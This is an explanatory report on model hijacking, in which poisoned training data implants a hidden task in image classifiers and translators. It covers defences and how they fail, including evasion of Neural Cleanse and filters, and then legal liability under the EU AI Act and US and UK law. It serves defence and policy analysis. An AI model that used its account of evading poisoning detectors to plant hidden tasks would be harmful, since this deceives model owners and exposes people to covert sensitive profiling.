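The owner of a model can look for a hidden task in the training data, the trained model, the queries and the outputs. Most of the tools for this come from research on backdoors with one fixed output. In March 2026, Shi and colleagues wrote that no dedicated defence against model hijacking existed. This seems to be true of attacks that implant a task, though two defences for unpoisoned models were published in 2024. STDLens (2023), a method for protecting federated learning, is described in its title as resilient to "model hijacking", but there the term means corrupted updates that make an object detector misbehave.

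### Filtering the training data

Si and colleagues tested whether the filter ONION could detect the doctored translations that Ditto adds to a training set. ONION removes each word of a sentence in turn and uses a language model to measure how much more probable the rest becomes. A word that doesn't fit gets a high score. Si and colleagues flagged each sentence whose average score exceeded a threshold.

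The test used 1,000 doctored and 1,000 ordinary translations, but the real training set has 63,450 doctored and 4,548,885 ordinary ones, or about 72 ordinary translations for each doctored one. The last two columns of the table apply the measured rates to the full training set.

| Threshold | Doctored flagged | Ordinary flagged | Doctored share of all flagged | Doctored left unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
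| −0.27 | 97.1% | 94.8% | 1.4% | 1,800 |
| −0.12 | 94.9% | 88.6% | 1.5% | 3,200 |
| 0.01 | 84.9% | 72.3% | 1.6% | 9,600 |
| 0.066 | 77.2% | 51.1% | 2.1% | 14,500 |

Even at the highest threshold, only about 2% of the flagged sentences are doctored. Someone checking them by hand would have to read about 48 to find one doctored sentence, compared with 73 without the filter.

Si and colleagues conclude that Ditto can bypass such defences, but an owner could discard every flagged sentence. At the highest threshold, about 14,500 doctored translations would remain. In their experiments, 15,863 doctored translations gave the hidden task a success rate of 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. Discarding the same number of sentences at random would leave about 31,000 doctored ones, enough for a success rate of roughly 76%. The owner would lose half of the ordinary data but keep 2.2 million sentence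 pairs, which may be plenty for fine-tuning. Si and colleagues didn't retrain a translator on the filtered data, so the effect of filtering is an estimate.

The case for discarding flagged data is stronger for summaries. With long film reviews as the hidden task, a threshold of 0.01 flagged every doctored summary in the sample and 50.6% of the ordinary ones. An owner willing to lose about half the news articles could therefore remove almost all of the doctored summaries.

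Deleting only the suspicious words works less well. At the highest threshold, ONION found 29% of the marker words in the doctored translations, and a third of the words it flagged were harmless. The model would probably still learn the code from the remaining 71%.

In poisoned image sets, the best clue is a label that doesn't match the picture, such as "cat" on a 3 disguised as a truck. For the attack that hides sentences in pictures, the designers tested a filter that uses this clue. It calculates the centre of each class from clean data and discards any training example too far from the centre of its labelled class, so it is likely to discard a horse labelled "airplane". The filter reduced accuracy on the hidden task almost to the level of guessing, but it also lowered utility by about 15% on average, presumably because it discards unusual pictures with correct labels.

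EPIC is a defense that drops examples during training if few others push the weights in a similar direction. In tests, the hidden task still worked in most cases after EPIC was applied, probably because the attacker adds a thousand examples of each hidden class, and these push the weights in similar directions.

Another way to use the labels is to train a classifier on trusted data and discard every example whose label differs from the classifier's prediction, though nobody seems to have tested this on a hidden task. A classifier that labels 89.7% of ordinary images correctly, like the clean model in the 2022 experiments, would wrongly discard about 5,150 of the 50,000 ordinary images. If its predictions for the 40,000 poisoned images are unrelated to the attacker's labels, it would also discard about 36,000 of those. About 87% of the discarded images would then be poisoned, compared with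 2% for ONION. A classifier trained on a small trusted set would make more mistakes, but even one that is right only 70% of the time would discard more poisoned images than ordinary ones.

Owners who can't identify the bad examples can limit how much any single example affects training. Differentially private training, or DP-SGD, caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the total. A smaller privacy budget, ε, means more noise and stronger protection. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 this way on their poisoned dataset, with budgets from 0.5 to 16. Under the strictest budgets, accuracy on both the original and hidden tasks fell to chance or below. Accuracy on both began to recover at ε = 4 and was almost back to normal at ε = 8.

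DP-SGD isn't well suited to defending against this attack. It limits the influence of one or a few examples, but here the attacker supplied the whole dataset. The noise it adds isn't specific to the hidden task, so it damages performance on both tasks.

### Inspecting and repairing the trained model

Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct a trigger from the finished model, a method called trigger inversion. For each label t, it searches for a mask M and a pattern P that minimise

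L(f((1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ P), t) + λ‖M‖

averaged over clean pictures x. The mask determines which pixels the pattern replaces. The first term is low if the altered pictures get the label t, and the second keeps the mask small. Making a clean network call every picture a "speed limit" normally takes a large mask, but in a network with the yellow-square backdoor, a small one is enough. Neural Cleanse therefore looks for a label whose mask is much smaller than the rest. If the masks for five labels cover 90, 95, 100, 105 and 20 pixels, the label with 20 is suspicious.

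This method assumes a small trigger and a single target label. Chameleon has neither, because its disguise covers the whole picture and its digits map to ten different labels. Even if a small pattern existed for each label, all ten masks would be small, so none would stand out.

Salem and colleagues argue that knowing one disguised sample doesn't help an owner recognise others, because the samples have no common feature. They didn't test this. The same Camouflager disguises every sample, so it may leave similar artefacts in all of them. An owner could build a Camouflager from the published description and train a detector on its pictures, though the detector might miss samples disguised by a different Camouflager.

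Neural Cleanse may have a better chance against the people counter that recognises faces when one pixel is off. The four people it looks for appear in fewer than 2% of the training photographs, so with the pixel off, the network should give nearly every picture the label that means "none of them". This resembles a standard backdoor with a tiny trigger. But malicious training code can add a third loss term that trains the network to evade a particular detector, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov report that this worked against Neural Cleanse.

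Activation clustering runs the training data through the trained network. For each label, it collects the last hidden layer's activations and divides them into two groups. In a class with a standard backdoor, one group contains the ordinary examples and the other, usually much smaller, contains those with the trigger. The method assumes that the network processes the two kinds of examples differently, even though it gives them the same label.

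This assumption may still hold for a hidden task. In the 2022 experiments with digits, the "cat" class contained 5,000 cats and about 4,000 3s, disguised in a way meant to keep their features similar to those of a 3. The two groups might separate clearly, but a test that looks for an unusually small group would miss the attack because the disguised 3s make up 44% of the class. Nobody seems to have tried activation clustering on Chameleon. It can't be applied directly to Ditto because a translator has no fixed labels for sorting the examples.

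In the closest test, Shi and colleagues mapped the features of a clean distilled dataset and a poisoned one. The two sets of points were thoroughly mixed, and the researchers take this as proof that feature analysis can't find the attack. But the map has only two dimensions, so it could hide a difference that exists in the full set of features. An owner may also have no clean group of images to separate from the bad one, because every image in the poisoned dataset comes from the attacker.

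Pruning removes neurons that are rarely active on clean data, on the assumption that the backdoor uses neurons the original task doesn't need. That assumption fits BadNets, where some neurons responded only to the yellow square used as a trigger. But a hidden task can share features such as edges and shapes with the original task, so removing idle neurons may leave it intact. Malekzadeh and colleagues' smile detectors often kept their hidden task after pruning removed up to half of their weights. The papers on Chameleon, Ditto, CAMH and Osmosis Distillation report no pruning tests.

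Fine-tuning on clean data is meant to make the network forget the hidden task, but this doesn't always happen. In the earlier two-weight example, the original task requires 2a + b = 4, the hidden task requires a − b = −1, and the hijacked model has a = 1 and b = 2. Further training on the original task alone changes nothing, because the model's loss on that task is already zero.

The owner can get around this with weight decay, a small penalty for large weights. The smallest weights that satisfy 2a + b = 4 are a = 1.6 and b = 0.8, so training with a very small penalty moves the weights close to those values. The original task still works, but a − b is now about 0.8 instead of −1, and the hidden task fails. In practice, random variation during training can also move the weights away from the hidden task. Meier and colleagues removed a hidden task this way when they fine-tuned their leaking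 language models. Fine-tuning is therefore worth trying against Chameleon and Ditto, but the owner needs data from a source the attacker doesn't control.

### Checking and altering queries

An owner who can't repair a hijacked model can try to destroy a query's disguise before it reaches the model. Salem and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it, on clean CIFAR-10 images and passed each query through it. The attack's success rate fell from 99% to 11.1% for digits and from 73.7% to 18.4% for faces, both close to guessing. But accuracy on objects also fell, by 37.2 points to about 52% in the model with hidden digits and by 41.6 points to about 44% in the one with hidden faces. Both are too low for a useful classifier.

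Some of this loss probably occurred because Salem and colleagues denoised only the queries, so a network trained on the original pictures had to classify rebuilt ones. Denoising the training images too would remove this mismatch and might also erase the hidden features before the network could learn them. The researchers mention this option but don't report testing it.

He et al. tried four denoising methods on CAMH, using a ResNet-34 with traffic signs as the original task and house numbers as the hidden one.

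| Method | Traffic signs correct | House numbers correct |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| Wavelet filter | 87.4% | 91.2% |
| Median filter | 88.8% | 90.1% |
| Bilateral filter | 30.6% | 71.2% |
| Autoencoder | 35.7% | 69.8% |

All four methods harmed the original task more than the hidden one, though for the median filter the difference was tiny. CAMH doesn't disguise its queries, so a house number is still readable after denoising, whereas Chameleon depends on fine details that an autoencoder removes. But a traffic-sign service should be able to catch CAMH's queries easily by rejecting pictures that don't show a traffic sign.

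A filter can also use the model's certainty. Salem and colleagues compared the entropy of the model's answers for ordinary and disguised pictures and found that the two distributions overlapped, so any threshold would reject many ordinary queries or let many disguised ones through. The owner would also need disguised pictures to choose a good threshold, and normally doesn't have any.

STRIP, another entropy test, blends each query with several other pictures and measures how much the network's answers vary. If a yellow square on a stop sign triggers a backdoor and survives the blending, the network would label every blend "speed limit", so the entropy would be low. An ordinary stop sign would get more varied answers. Shi and colleagues tried STRIP on an object classifier with digits as the hidden task, and the entropy of the attacker's samples closely matched that of the clean ones. They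 explain that blending destroys the fine details that carry the hidden task. The samples pass the test because the hidden task stops working, so an owner might do better to alter the queries slightly than to measure entropy.

All these filters judge one query at a time. An owner could also look for patterns across a customer's queries, though the papers on hijacking don't test this. For Chameleon, the owner could send each picture to a second classifier trained on independent data and count how often the two disagree. Suppose they disagree on 20% of ordinary pictures and 90% of disguised ones. An alarm set to go off at eight or more disagreements in ten queries would catch 93% of batches of ten disguised pictures, but would go off for only about one in 13,000 batches of ten ordinary ones. Hijackers could lower their chance of being caught by using many accounts or mixing in ordinary pictures.

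Other attacks on image classifiers also leave patterns in the logs. Adversarial reprogramming puts the same frame around every picture, and Salem and colleagues note that an owner who knows the frame can easily block it. HijackFL sends the same picture several times with different cloaks. The label attack that leaks training data needs thousands of almost black images. Ditto and SnatchML leave the queries unaltered, so an owner would find few signs of them except an unusual subject or number of requests.

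### Limiting and rewriting outputs

Returning only the top label would stop CAMH from hiding many classes behind a few labels. With ten labels, a single query can distinguish at most ten of CAMH's 43 traffic signs, so accuracy couldn't exceed 10/43, or 23%, if the signs were equally common. The attacker might exceed this limit by sending each picture several times with different noise patterns. The restriction would also remove the probabilities that HijackFL compares and most of what SnatchML uses. These conclusions follow from how the attacks work, not from experiments. The defence wouldn't affect Chameleon or the people counter, which need only the top label.

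For text generators, the owner could have a second model paraphrase each output. Meier and colleagues accept that this works against TrojanStego. Ditto's code may be harder to destroy, because it depends on the number of marker words in the sentence, not their order. Suppose a translation contains eight words from the "positive" set and two from the "negative" one. If a paraphrase replaces half of them with words equally likely to come from either set, the expected count is 6.5 to 3.5, and the attacker will usually still read "positive". The paraphrase would have to replace nearly all the function words to hide the answer reliably. A grammar checker might do more damage with fewer changes, because many of Ditto's marker words are grammatical errors. Neither method has been tested on Ditto.

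### Protecting a model that nobody has poisoned

Cleaning the data or the weights doesn't stop SnatchML, which extracts a second task from a model trained without tampering. *Model for Peanuts* (Ghorbel, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the SnatchML paper, tests two ways to train a model that reveals less.

The first, meta-unlearning, trains the model to do the original task well and the hidden task badly. Each round has two steps:

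θ′ = θ − α∇L_o(θ)

θ ← θ + β∇L_h(θ′)

The first step lowers the loss on the original task, such as recognising emotions. The second raises the loss on the hidden task, such as identifying people. The printed algorithm keeps only the second change to the weights, but the actual program presumably keeps both, because otherwise the model would never learn the original task. Ghorbel and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0.01, because a larger β harmed the original task too much.

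Meta-unlearning was tested against SnatchML and against a stronger attacker who has enough labelled samples to train a separate network for the hidden task. Each table cell shows accuracy without and with meta-unlearning.

| Emotion recogniser | Emotions | People, separate network | People, SnatchML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 94% → 67% | 84% → 12% | 29% → 33% |
| ResNet-9 | 95% → 62% | 41% → 11% | 21% → 27% |
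| MobileNet | 93% → 77% | 65% → 50% | 24% → 23% |

Meta-unlearning greatly weakened the separate network in two of the three cases but gave no useful protection against SnatchML, the attack it was meant to stop. It also made the original models much worse at recognising emotions. The results were similar when the original task was recognising gender and the hidden task was recognising ethnicity.

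A model can have a high loss on the hidden task and still retain the information. On the task of distinguishing viral from bacterial pneumonia in chest X-rays, meta-unlearning lowered the separate network's accuracy from 70% to 37.9%. Because there are only two possible answers, an attacker who noticed that the network was usually wrong could reverse each answer and be right 62.1% of the time. A better defence would aim for the accuracy of random guessing instead of the highest possible loss.

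Meta-unlearning also requires the vendor to name the hidden task in advance and to have labelled examples of it. For example, an emotion recogniser trained to forget identities may still reveal ethnicity.

The second defence, compression, aims to leave the network no spare capacity for a hidden task, and it doesn't require the vendor to predict what that task is. Ghorbel and colleagues trained networks at 14 widths, from a tenth to three-quarters of the original width, and chose the one that best balanced a low loss on the original task against a small number of weights.

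Compression lowered accuracy on the original task by at most 2.6 points, much less than meta-unlearning did, but the protection was uneven. For a ResNet-9 that recognises emotions, SnatchML's accuracy at identifying people from the scores fell from 25.7% to 21.7% on CK+ and from 23.2% to 14.4% on Olivetti. The largest drop was for pneumonia, where accuracy at inferring the type of infection from a ResNet-9's scores fell from 76.4% to 54.1%, close to guessing. For the two other networks, it was already 54.4% without compression, so the uncompressed ResNet-9 may have been unusually revealing. Using the ResNet-9's internal features instead of its scores still gave 75.6% accuracy after compression, so the defence does little against an attacker who can look inside the model.

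## Who is responsible for a hijacked model

Saving money is a weak reason to hijack a model. In 2022, Salem and colleagues cited hosting prices of $0.11 to $2.44 an hour, which comes to about $80 to $1,780 a month for a model that runs all the time.

To avoid that bill, the attacker has to collect and label thousands of samples, train a program to disguise them, get them into someone's training set and wait for the owner to deploy the model. If this took a programmer 40 hours at $50 an hour, the work would cost the same as 25 months of the cheapest hosting. An attacker who needed the most expensive hosting would recover the money in little more than a month, but the classifiers in these experiments are small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

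Hijacking a text model is an even worse deal for the attacker. At the $5 per thousand records that Si and colleagues cite, classifying 63,450 film reviews would cost the owner about $317, plus $0.05 an hour for hosting. But judging by the main experiment, a Ditto attacker would first have to alter 63,450 translations, which means running a masked language model about six million times.

A cheap general-purpose language model would sort the same reviews on request. At an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens and 100 tokens per review, the job would cost 63 cents. Even at a hundred times that price, it would cost $63, a fifth of the owner's bill.

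### How criminals steal AI computing

Criminals run AI models at other people's expense through LLMjacking, which is easier than poisoning. They get access to language models with stolen credentials or through unprotected servers. Shivam (2026), writing in *Business Standard*, reports a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which attackers sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a campaign in which criminals looked for exposed AI servers, checked that they worked and made money from the access. Between December 2025 and January 2026, researchers' decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions, an average of 972 a day.

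KPMG's *AI emerging threat* describes how a compromised version of LiteLLM, a popular tool that passes requests to AI services, stored every access key that went through it. KPMG estimates that fraudulent use of a stolen key can cost the victim thousands of dollars an hour, hundreds of times the highest hosting price in the 2022 paper. The thief can also use a general model immediately, while a hijacker has to wait for a narrow classifier that may never be deployed.

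Hijacking does have two advantages for a patient attacker. The owner can't end it by changing passwords, and it doesn't have to attract attention. Sysdig, a cloud-security company, recommends investigating sudden rises in usage or spending, but a few hundred disguised pictures a day wouldn't cause such a rise.

The hijacking papers report experiments, not incidents. For example, Ghorbel and colleagues tested SnatchML on Amazon's cloud service but attacked only models they had put there themselves. They told Amazon what they had found.

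### Framing an owner or hiding an operator

Framing the model's owner is a more plausible motive for hijacking than saving money, because it requires someone else's model. Salem and colleagues suggest that an attacker could turn a harmless image classifier into one that guesses people's sexuality. In an account by CISPA, Salem also describes a model that mass-produces toxic comments for social media.

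To frame the owner in public, the attacker has to show that the model does the forbidden task. With the Chameleon attack, they would have to publish the disguise program and the label table, and a sceptic would ask who built them. An accusation based on Ditto would be more convincing, because anyone could submit an unaltered text and count words in the answer. An attacker could also blackmail the owner by demonstrating the task in private.

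Hiding who runs a forbidden service is a weaker motive for hijacking a model. A hijacked public model lets the operator avoid renting a server in their own name, but every query leaves a record with the host. Someone with enough labelled portraits to poison a classifier could train a small classifier of their own and run it at home, where no company would have a record of it.

The poisoning studies also have not shown that a seriously harmful hidden task would work. Their hidden tasks were mostly reading digits, recognising objects and traffic signs, sorting news and judging sentiment. The face task in the 2022 paper involved makeup, smiles and open mouths. The people counter that recognises four chosen individuals comes closer to a seriously harmful task, as do the experiments on inferring race or ethnicity from the scores of other face classifiers. These results do not establish how well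 a classifier could infer sexual orientation, or whether faces contain enough information to do so.

### A forbidden classifier under EU law

Suppose a developer in France trains an object classifier on pictures from many contributors. One contributor, the attacker, supplies portraits disguised as pictures of animals and vehicles. The label "bird" on a disguised portrait means the attacker believes the person is gay, and "ship" means straight. Another company hosts the finished model, and a repository offers a copy of its weights. The attacker uploads new disguised portraits to the hosted model and uses the labels it returns to sort people.

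The main EU law on such systems is the AI Act of 2024, which the Digital Omnibus on AI amended. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the EU published the amendments on 24 July 2026, to take effect three days later. But many provisions have their own starting dates, which appear in the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

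| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring sexual orientation from biometric data | 2 February 2025 |
| Bans on AI for sexual images without consent and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for systems that are high-risk because of their use | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The rest of this example assumes the law as it will stand in December 2026. None of the provisions mentions hidden tasks, so how they apply to each party is an inference from their wording.

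The relevant ban is in Article 5(1)(g). The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bans placing a biometric categorisation system on the market, putting it into service "for this specific purpose", or using it. The forbidden purpose is to sort individual people by their biometric data to work out their race, sexual orientation, sex life, trade union membership, or political, religious or philosophical views.

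Freshfields, a law firm, explains that under the European Commission's guidelines the ban applies only if several conditions are all met. The first is that there is a biometric categorisation system, which Article 3(40) defines as an AI system "for the purpose of" assigning people to categories based on their biometric data. In the example, the developer's purpose is to recognise objects and the attacker's is to sort people, so whether the model meets this definition depends on whose purpose counts.

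The separate definition of "intended purpose" favours the developer. It means the use the provider intends, as stated in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. A provider is roughly whoever develops a system and releases it under their own name. If the ban follows that definition, the French classifier isn't a biometric categorisation system, because every document describes it as an object classifier.

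Under this reading, the Act could still cover the attacker. The disguise program, the hosted classifier and the label table together form a second system, which takes a portrait and returns a guess about a person. The attacker assembled this system, whose only purpose is the forbidden one, and would therefore be both its provider and its user. The Act also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if someone uses the system's output inside it. A deployer is someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, but the definition excludes purely personal, non-professional use, so some of these rules might not apply to a private hobbyist.

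A portrait disguised as a truck probably still counts as biometric data when the attacker handles it. The Act defines biometric data as personal data that come from technical processing of someone's physical characteristics, and gives facial images as an example. The disguised picture comes from processing a face, and the attacker knows whose face it was. The host sees only a truck, so it is much harder to argue that the host knowingly handles such data.

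Poor accuracy probably wouldn't be a defence either, because a system can be forbidden for what it tries to infer even if most of its guesses are wrong. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a banned system that uses photographs to sort social media users by their "assumed" sexual orientation, in order to show them personalised advertisements.

The Act makes an exception for categorisation that is an unavoidable side feature of another service. DATUREX's *Recital 16* reproduces the Act's explanation that such a feature can't, for technical reasons, work without the main service. The hidden task can't work without the object classifier either, but Article 3(40) also requires the feature to be strictly necessary. An object classifier doesn't need to sort people by sexual orientation, so the exception shouldn't apply.

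The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of global turnover, according to *Biometric Categorization Prohibited*, a compliance reference from myctrl.tools. An anonymous attacker may be hard to find and have little money, so a regulator or a victim might well look at the companies involved instead.

### The data supplier and the developer

A data supplier who knowingly provides the disguised portraits is part of the attack. One who passes them on in good faith has no obvious duty under the AI Act, whose list of "operators" includes providers, deployers, importers and distributors, but not suppliers of training data. The developer could still sue the supplier if their contract contained promises about the data.

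From December 2027, Article 25(4) will require the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies tools, services, components or models for it. The article doesn't mention data, but a company that collects and labels pictures might count as supplying a service. The article exempts tools and components that a third party releases under a free and open-source licence, other than general-purpose AI models. A contributor who uploads free pictures to a shared collection would probably not need a written agreement.

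The developer has the best defence under the ban, as long as they neither knew about the hidden task nor advertised it. Releasing the model as open source wouldn't change this, because the Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its rules but not from the bans in Article 5.

A developer could also be at fault for failing to prevent the attack. Article 15 closely fits hijacking because it requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to change "their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting weaknesses in the system. Where appropriate, the protections must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data and tampering with pretrained components.

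Article 15 doesn't apply in the example, for two reasons. First, the duty starts in December 2027 at the earliest. Older systems will be covered only if their design changes significantly after the starting date, though those used by public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. Second, the classifier isn't high-risk, so the article wouldn't apply even after those dates. A system is high-risk because of its intended use or its place in a regulated product, and sorting photographs of animals and vehicles meets neither condition. An attacker can choose a harmless classifier like this one, whose developer has no legal duty to check for poisoning.

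The developer of a high-risk classifier, such as an emotion recogniser, will need to show reasonable precautions, but it isn't clear what those would be. The defences tested against hidden tasks either miss much of the poisoned data or damage the original task, and Article 15 requires measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", not perfect protection. Under the Omnibus, a product that meets the cybersecurity requirements of another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, will also count as meeting those of Article 15. A developer could therefore comply without testing for a hidden task.

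Article 25 might seem to move responsibility to the attacker. Anyone who changes an existing system so that it becomes high-risk takes over as its provider. The original provider then mainly has to cooperate by sharing documents and technical access, and doesn't have to do even that if it has clearly ruled out such a change.

This provision fits modifications made openly better than it fits hijacking. A poisoner acts before the system reaches the market, and the instructions and advertising that define its intended purpose stay the same. The provision may fit SnatchML better, where someone takes a finished emotion recogniser and builds an identification service around its scores, but it is debatable whether that person has changed the recogniser or only used it.

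### The host and the repository

The host's computer performs the forbidden sorting, so the word "use" in the ban is a greater risk to the host than to the developer. Article 5(1a) explicitly limits this risk for the two bans that start in December 2026. They forbid use only when a deployer uses a system for the purpose of making the illegal material, and the European Parliament and Council of the EU explain that accidental generation doesn't count.

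Article 5(1)(g) contains no such limit. A strict regulator could argue that lawmakers knew how to protect unwitting users and chose not to do so here. The host's best answer is that the definition of a biometric categorisation system includes a purpose, so a host who believes it is running an object classifier isn't using one. The word "purpose" thus protects the host as well as the developer, until someone shows the host what the model does. A host that kept answering the attacker's queries after that would have trouble claiming innocence.

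The repository's position is stronger. "Placing on the market" means making a system available in the EU for the first time, so it normally describes the developer's release, not a later copy. A repository that only stores weights also doesn't put the model into service or use it. It might still count as a distributor, because that term covers anyone else in the supply chain who makes a system available commercially, even free of charge.

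Hosts and repositories may also hope for protection under the EU's Digital Services Act, which the AI Act leaves untouched. Article 6 of that law shields a company from liability for information that it stores for its users, if it doesn't know that the information is illegal and removes it quickly after finding out. The protection fits these three businesses to different degrees:

- A repository stores weights that other people upload, which is close to the ordinary meaning of hosting.
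- A cloud company that rents servers to the developer also stores someone else's model, although it runs the model too.
- A company that answers queries with its own model produces the labels itself. They aren't information that a user gave it to store, so the exemption probably doesn't cover them.

So the company that hosts the classifier in the example may not be a host in the legal sense. Even where the exemption applies, it concerns liability for a user's information, and a company couldn't necessarily rely on it against a fine for its own breach of the AI Act.

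### The United States and the United Kingdom

American and British computer-misuse laws target the attacker. Neither was written with poisoned training data in mind, so how they apply to model hijacking is again an inference.

The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally cause damage without authorisation by sending information or code to a computer. Damage includes harm to the integrity of data or a program. A prosecutor could point to the poisoned training set and to any loss of accuracy on the original task. The defence would reply that the damage wasn't intentional, because a hijacker wants the model to keep working.

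Querying the model is harder to prosecute. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people don't exceed their authorised access merely by using information for an improper purpose if they were allowed to obtain it. An attacker who sends pictures to a public classifier uses the same access as every other user.

The Act's fraud provision also has an exception that closely matches parasitic computing. The provision doesn't apply if the attacker obtains only the use of a computer and that use is worth no more than $5,000 in a year. Running a model all year at the prices in the 2022 paper would cost between about $960 and $21,400, so the cheapest case would fall under the exception and the most expensive would not.

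The British Computer Misuse Act 1990 may be easier to apply to the poisoning. It covers unauthorised acts that impair a program or the reliability of data, and recklessness is enough. A hijacker who knows that poisoning often reduces a model's accuracy somewhat could be reckless even without intending it. The prosecution would still have to prove that the act was unauthorised, which is difficult if the attacker only published pictures and the developer's crawler collected them.

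Neither the United States nor Britain has a general ban equivalent to Article 5(1)(g) of the EU AI Act, so an owner there faces less legal risk from the hidden task itself. Other laws could still matter. Illinois, for example, requires companies to get consent before collecting scans of face geometry, and British data protection law gives special protection to information about sexual orientation. EU data protection law does the same and applies alongside the AI Act.

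### Proving who planted the task

An owner who discovers a hidden task may be a victim, but a dishonest owner could plant one, profit from it and blame an unknown contributor. The finished model would look the same in both cases, so investigators would need records from before the discovery to tell them apart.

The most useful evidence is a record of where each training example came from and when it arrived. If the disguised portraits all came from one outside account, that slightly supports the owner's claim to be a victim. Suppose that 90% of real attacks would leave such a trace, and that 60% of dishonest owners would create a false outside account to leave the same one. Someone who first thought the two explanations equally likely should then put the chance that the owner is a victim at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. A supplier with a verified identity and a long history of ordinary contributions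 would be stronger evidence, because an owner couldn't easily invent one afterwards.

Retraining could narrow the search further. Investigators would first retrain the model on the saved data with the original code and test the hidden task again. They would then leave out each supplier's data in turn. The results would point to different sources:

| Result of retraining | Most likely explanation |
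|---|---|
| The task returns with all the data but not without one supplier's | That supplier's data contained the poison |
| The task returns even with trusted replacement data | The training code implants it, or a clean model already allows it |
| The task doesn't return with the original data and code | Someone changed the weights or supplied different records |

Training is partly random, so investigators would need several runs of each kind, as well as a clean model for comparison. In a Chameleon case, they would also need the disguise program and the label table. An attacker who publishes these to frame the owner also gives investigators the tools to trace the poison. If the attacker keeps them secret, nobody may be able to repeat the hidden task.

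Even a clear result identifies the source of the task, not the person responsible. An employee could add poisoned pictures under a supplier's name. If the poison is in the training code, the owner might have written it or installed it unknowingly with a library.

Query logs can help identify who knew about the hidden task. Until someone publishes the label table, only the attacker and their associates can interpret the answers. An account that sent hundreds of disguised portraits in the model's first week probably belongs to one of them. The absence of such queries proves little, since an owner who planted the task could run a private copy of the model.

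The AI Act will require some of these records, but only for high-risk systems. Under Articles 12 and 19, such systems must log events automatically, and providers must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, generally at least six months. That may be too short if someone discovers the hidden task years after the poisoning. The articles also don't specify that providers must save the input pictures, except for certain identification systems. A log of only times and labels would show that someone received "bird" 400 times, but not what they had sent.

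The owner normally controls the logs and training records and could alter them. One solution is to calculate a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each file when it arrives and deposit the hash with an independent party. Changing even one pixel of the file later would change its hash. A matching hash would therefore show that the file is unchanged, but not that its contents were genuine to begin with.

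SnatchML gives a dishonest owner the best deniability, because the model contains no planted task. In an example from Ghorbel and colleagues, an owner secretly uses a reputable vendor's emotion recogniser to track members of minorities on camera. The owner can refer inspectors to the vendor, who can truthfully show that the training was clean, and retraining the model would confirm this.

The evidence is outside the model, in the collection of reference portraits and the program that compares scores. Inspectors could also check what the system saves. A company that only wants to know whether people look happy needs the label "happy". It has little reason to keep the full list of scores for every face, and even less reason to keep the values from an inner layer.

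### Whether the law can regulate by intended task

Ghorbel and colleagues use SnatchML to argue that risk-based regulation, such as the AI Act, assesses a model by the task it was trained for. This assumes that a model trained for one task is unlikely to learn another by accident. If an emotion recogniser can also identify people, checking its training and official purpose doesn't show that it is safe.

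The criticism is right about some of the Act's duties. The Act requires protection against poisoning and the keeping of logs only for high-risk systems, and whether a system counts as high-risk often depends on what the provider says it is for. These rules don't require the vendor of a harmless-looking classifier to measure what else its scores reveal.

But the Act also regulates uses beyond the intended task. Article 5(1)(g) also bans use, so an owner who uses a vendor's emotion recogniser to infer people's race from their faces should be in breach, whatever the vendor intended. Ghorbel and colleagues describe the Act as a proposal, citing a web page they consulted in 2023, before the EU adopted the final text. The law already covers the owner's conduct in their camera example, but that conduct is hard to detect.

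The bans that start in December 2026 go further because they also cover what a system can do. A provider may not release a system if its design or training makes the forbidden images "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical changes and it lacks adequate safeguards. The European Parliament and Council of the EU list data cleaning, filters and abuse detection among the possible measures. They add that providers who keep control of a system, for instance through a website, could also monitor and report misuse.

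A similar test could apply to classifiers that reveal sensitive traits, but it would need an accuracy threshold. SnatchML's inferences about ethnicity, for example, were better than uniform guessing but usually wrong. A threshold of any improvement over guessing could cover a large share of all models that process faces, while a legal requirement of near-perfect accuracy would miss systems that wrongly sort thousands of people.

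One possible compromise is to require vendors of face classifiers to publish how much the classifiers' outputs reveal about each trait on a fixed list, compared with guessing and with a classifier trained openly for that trait. Vendors would also have to state whether the result changes when customers receive only the top label. This wouldn't stop a determined owner, but it would show buyers and regulators which products need closer supervision. It would also make it harder for a vendor to claim later that a second use was unforeseeable.
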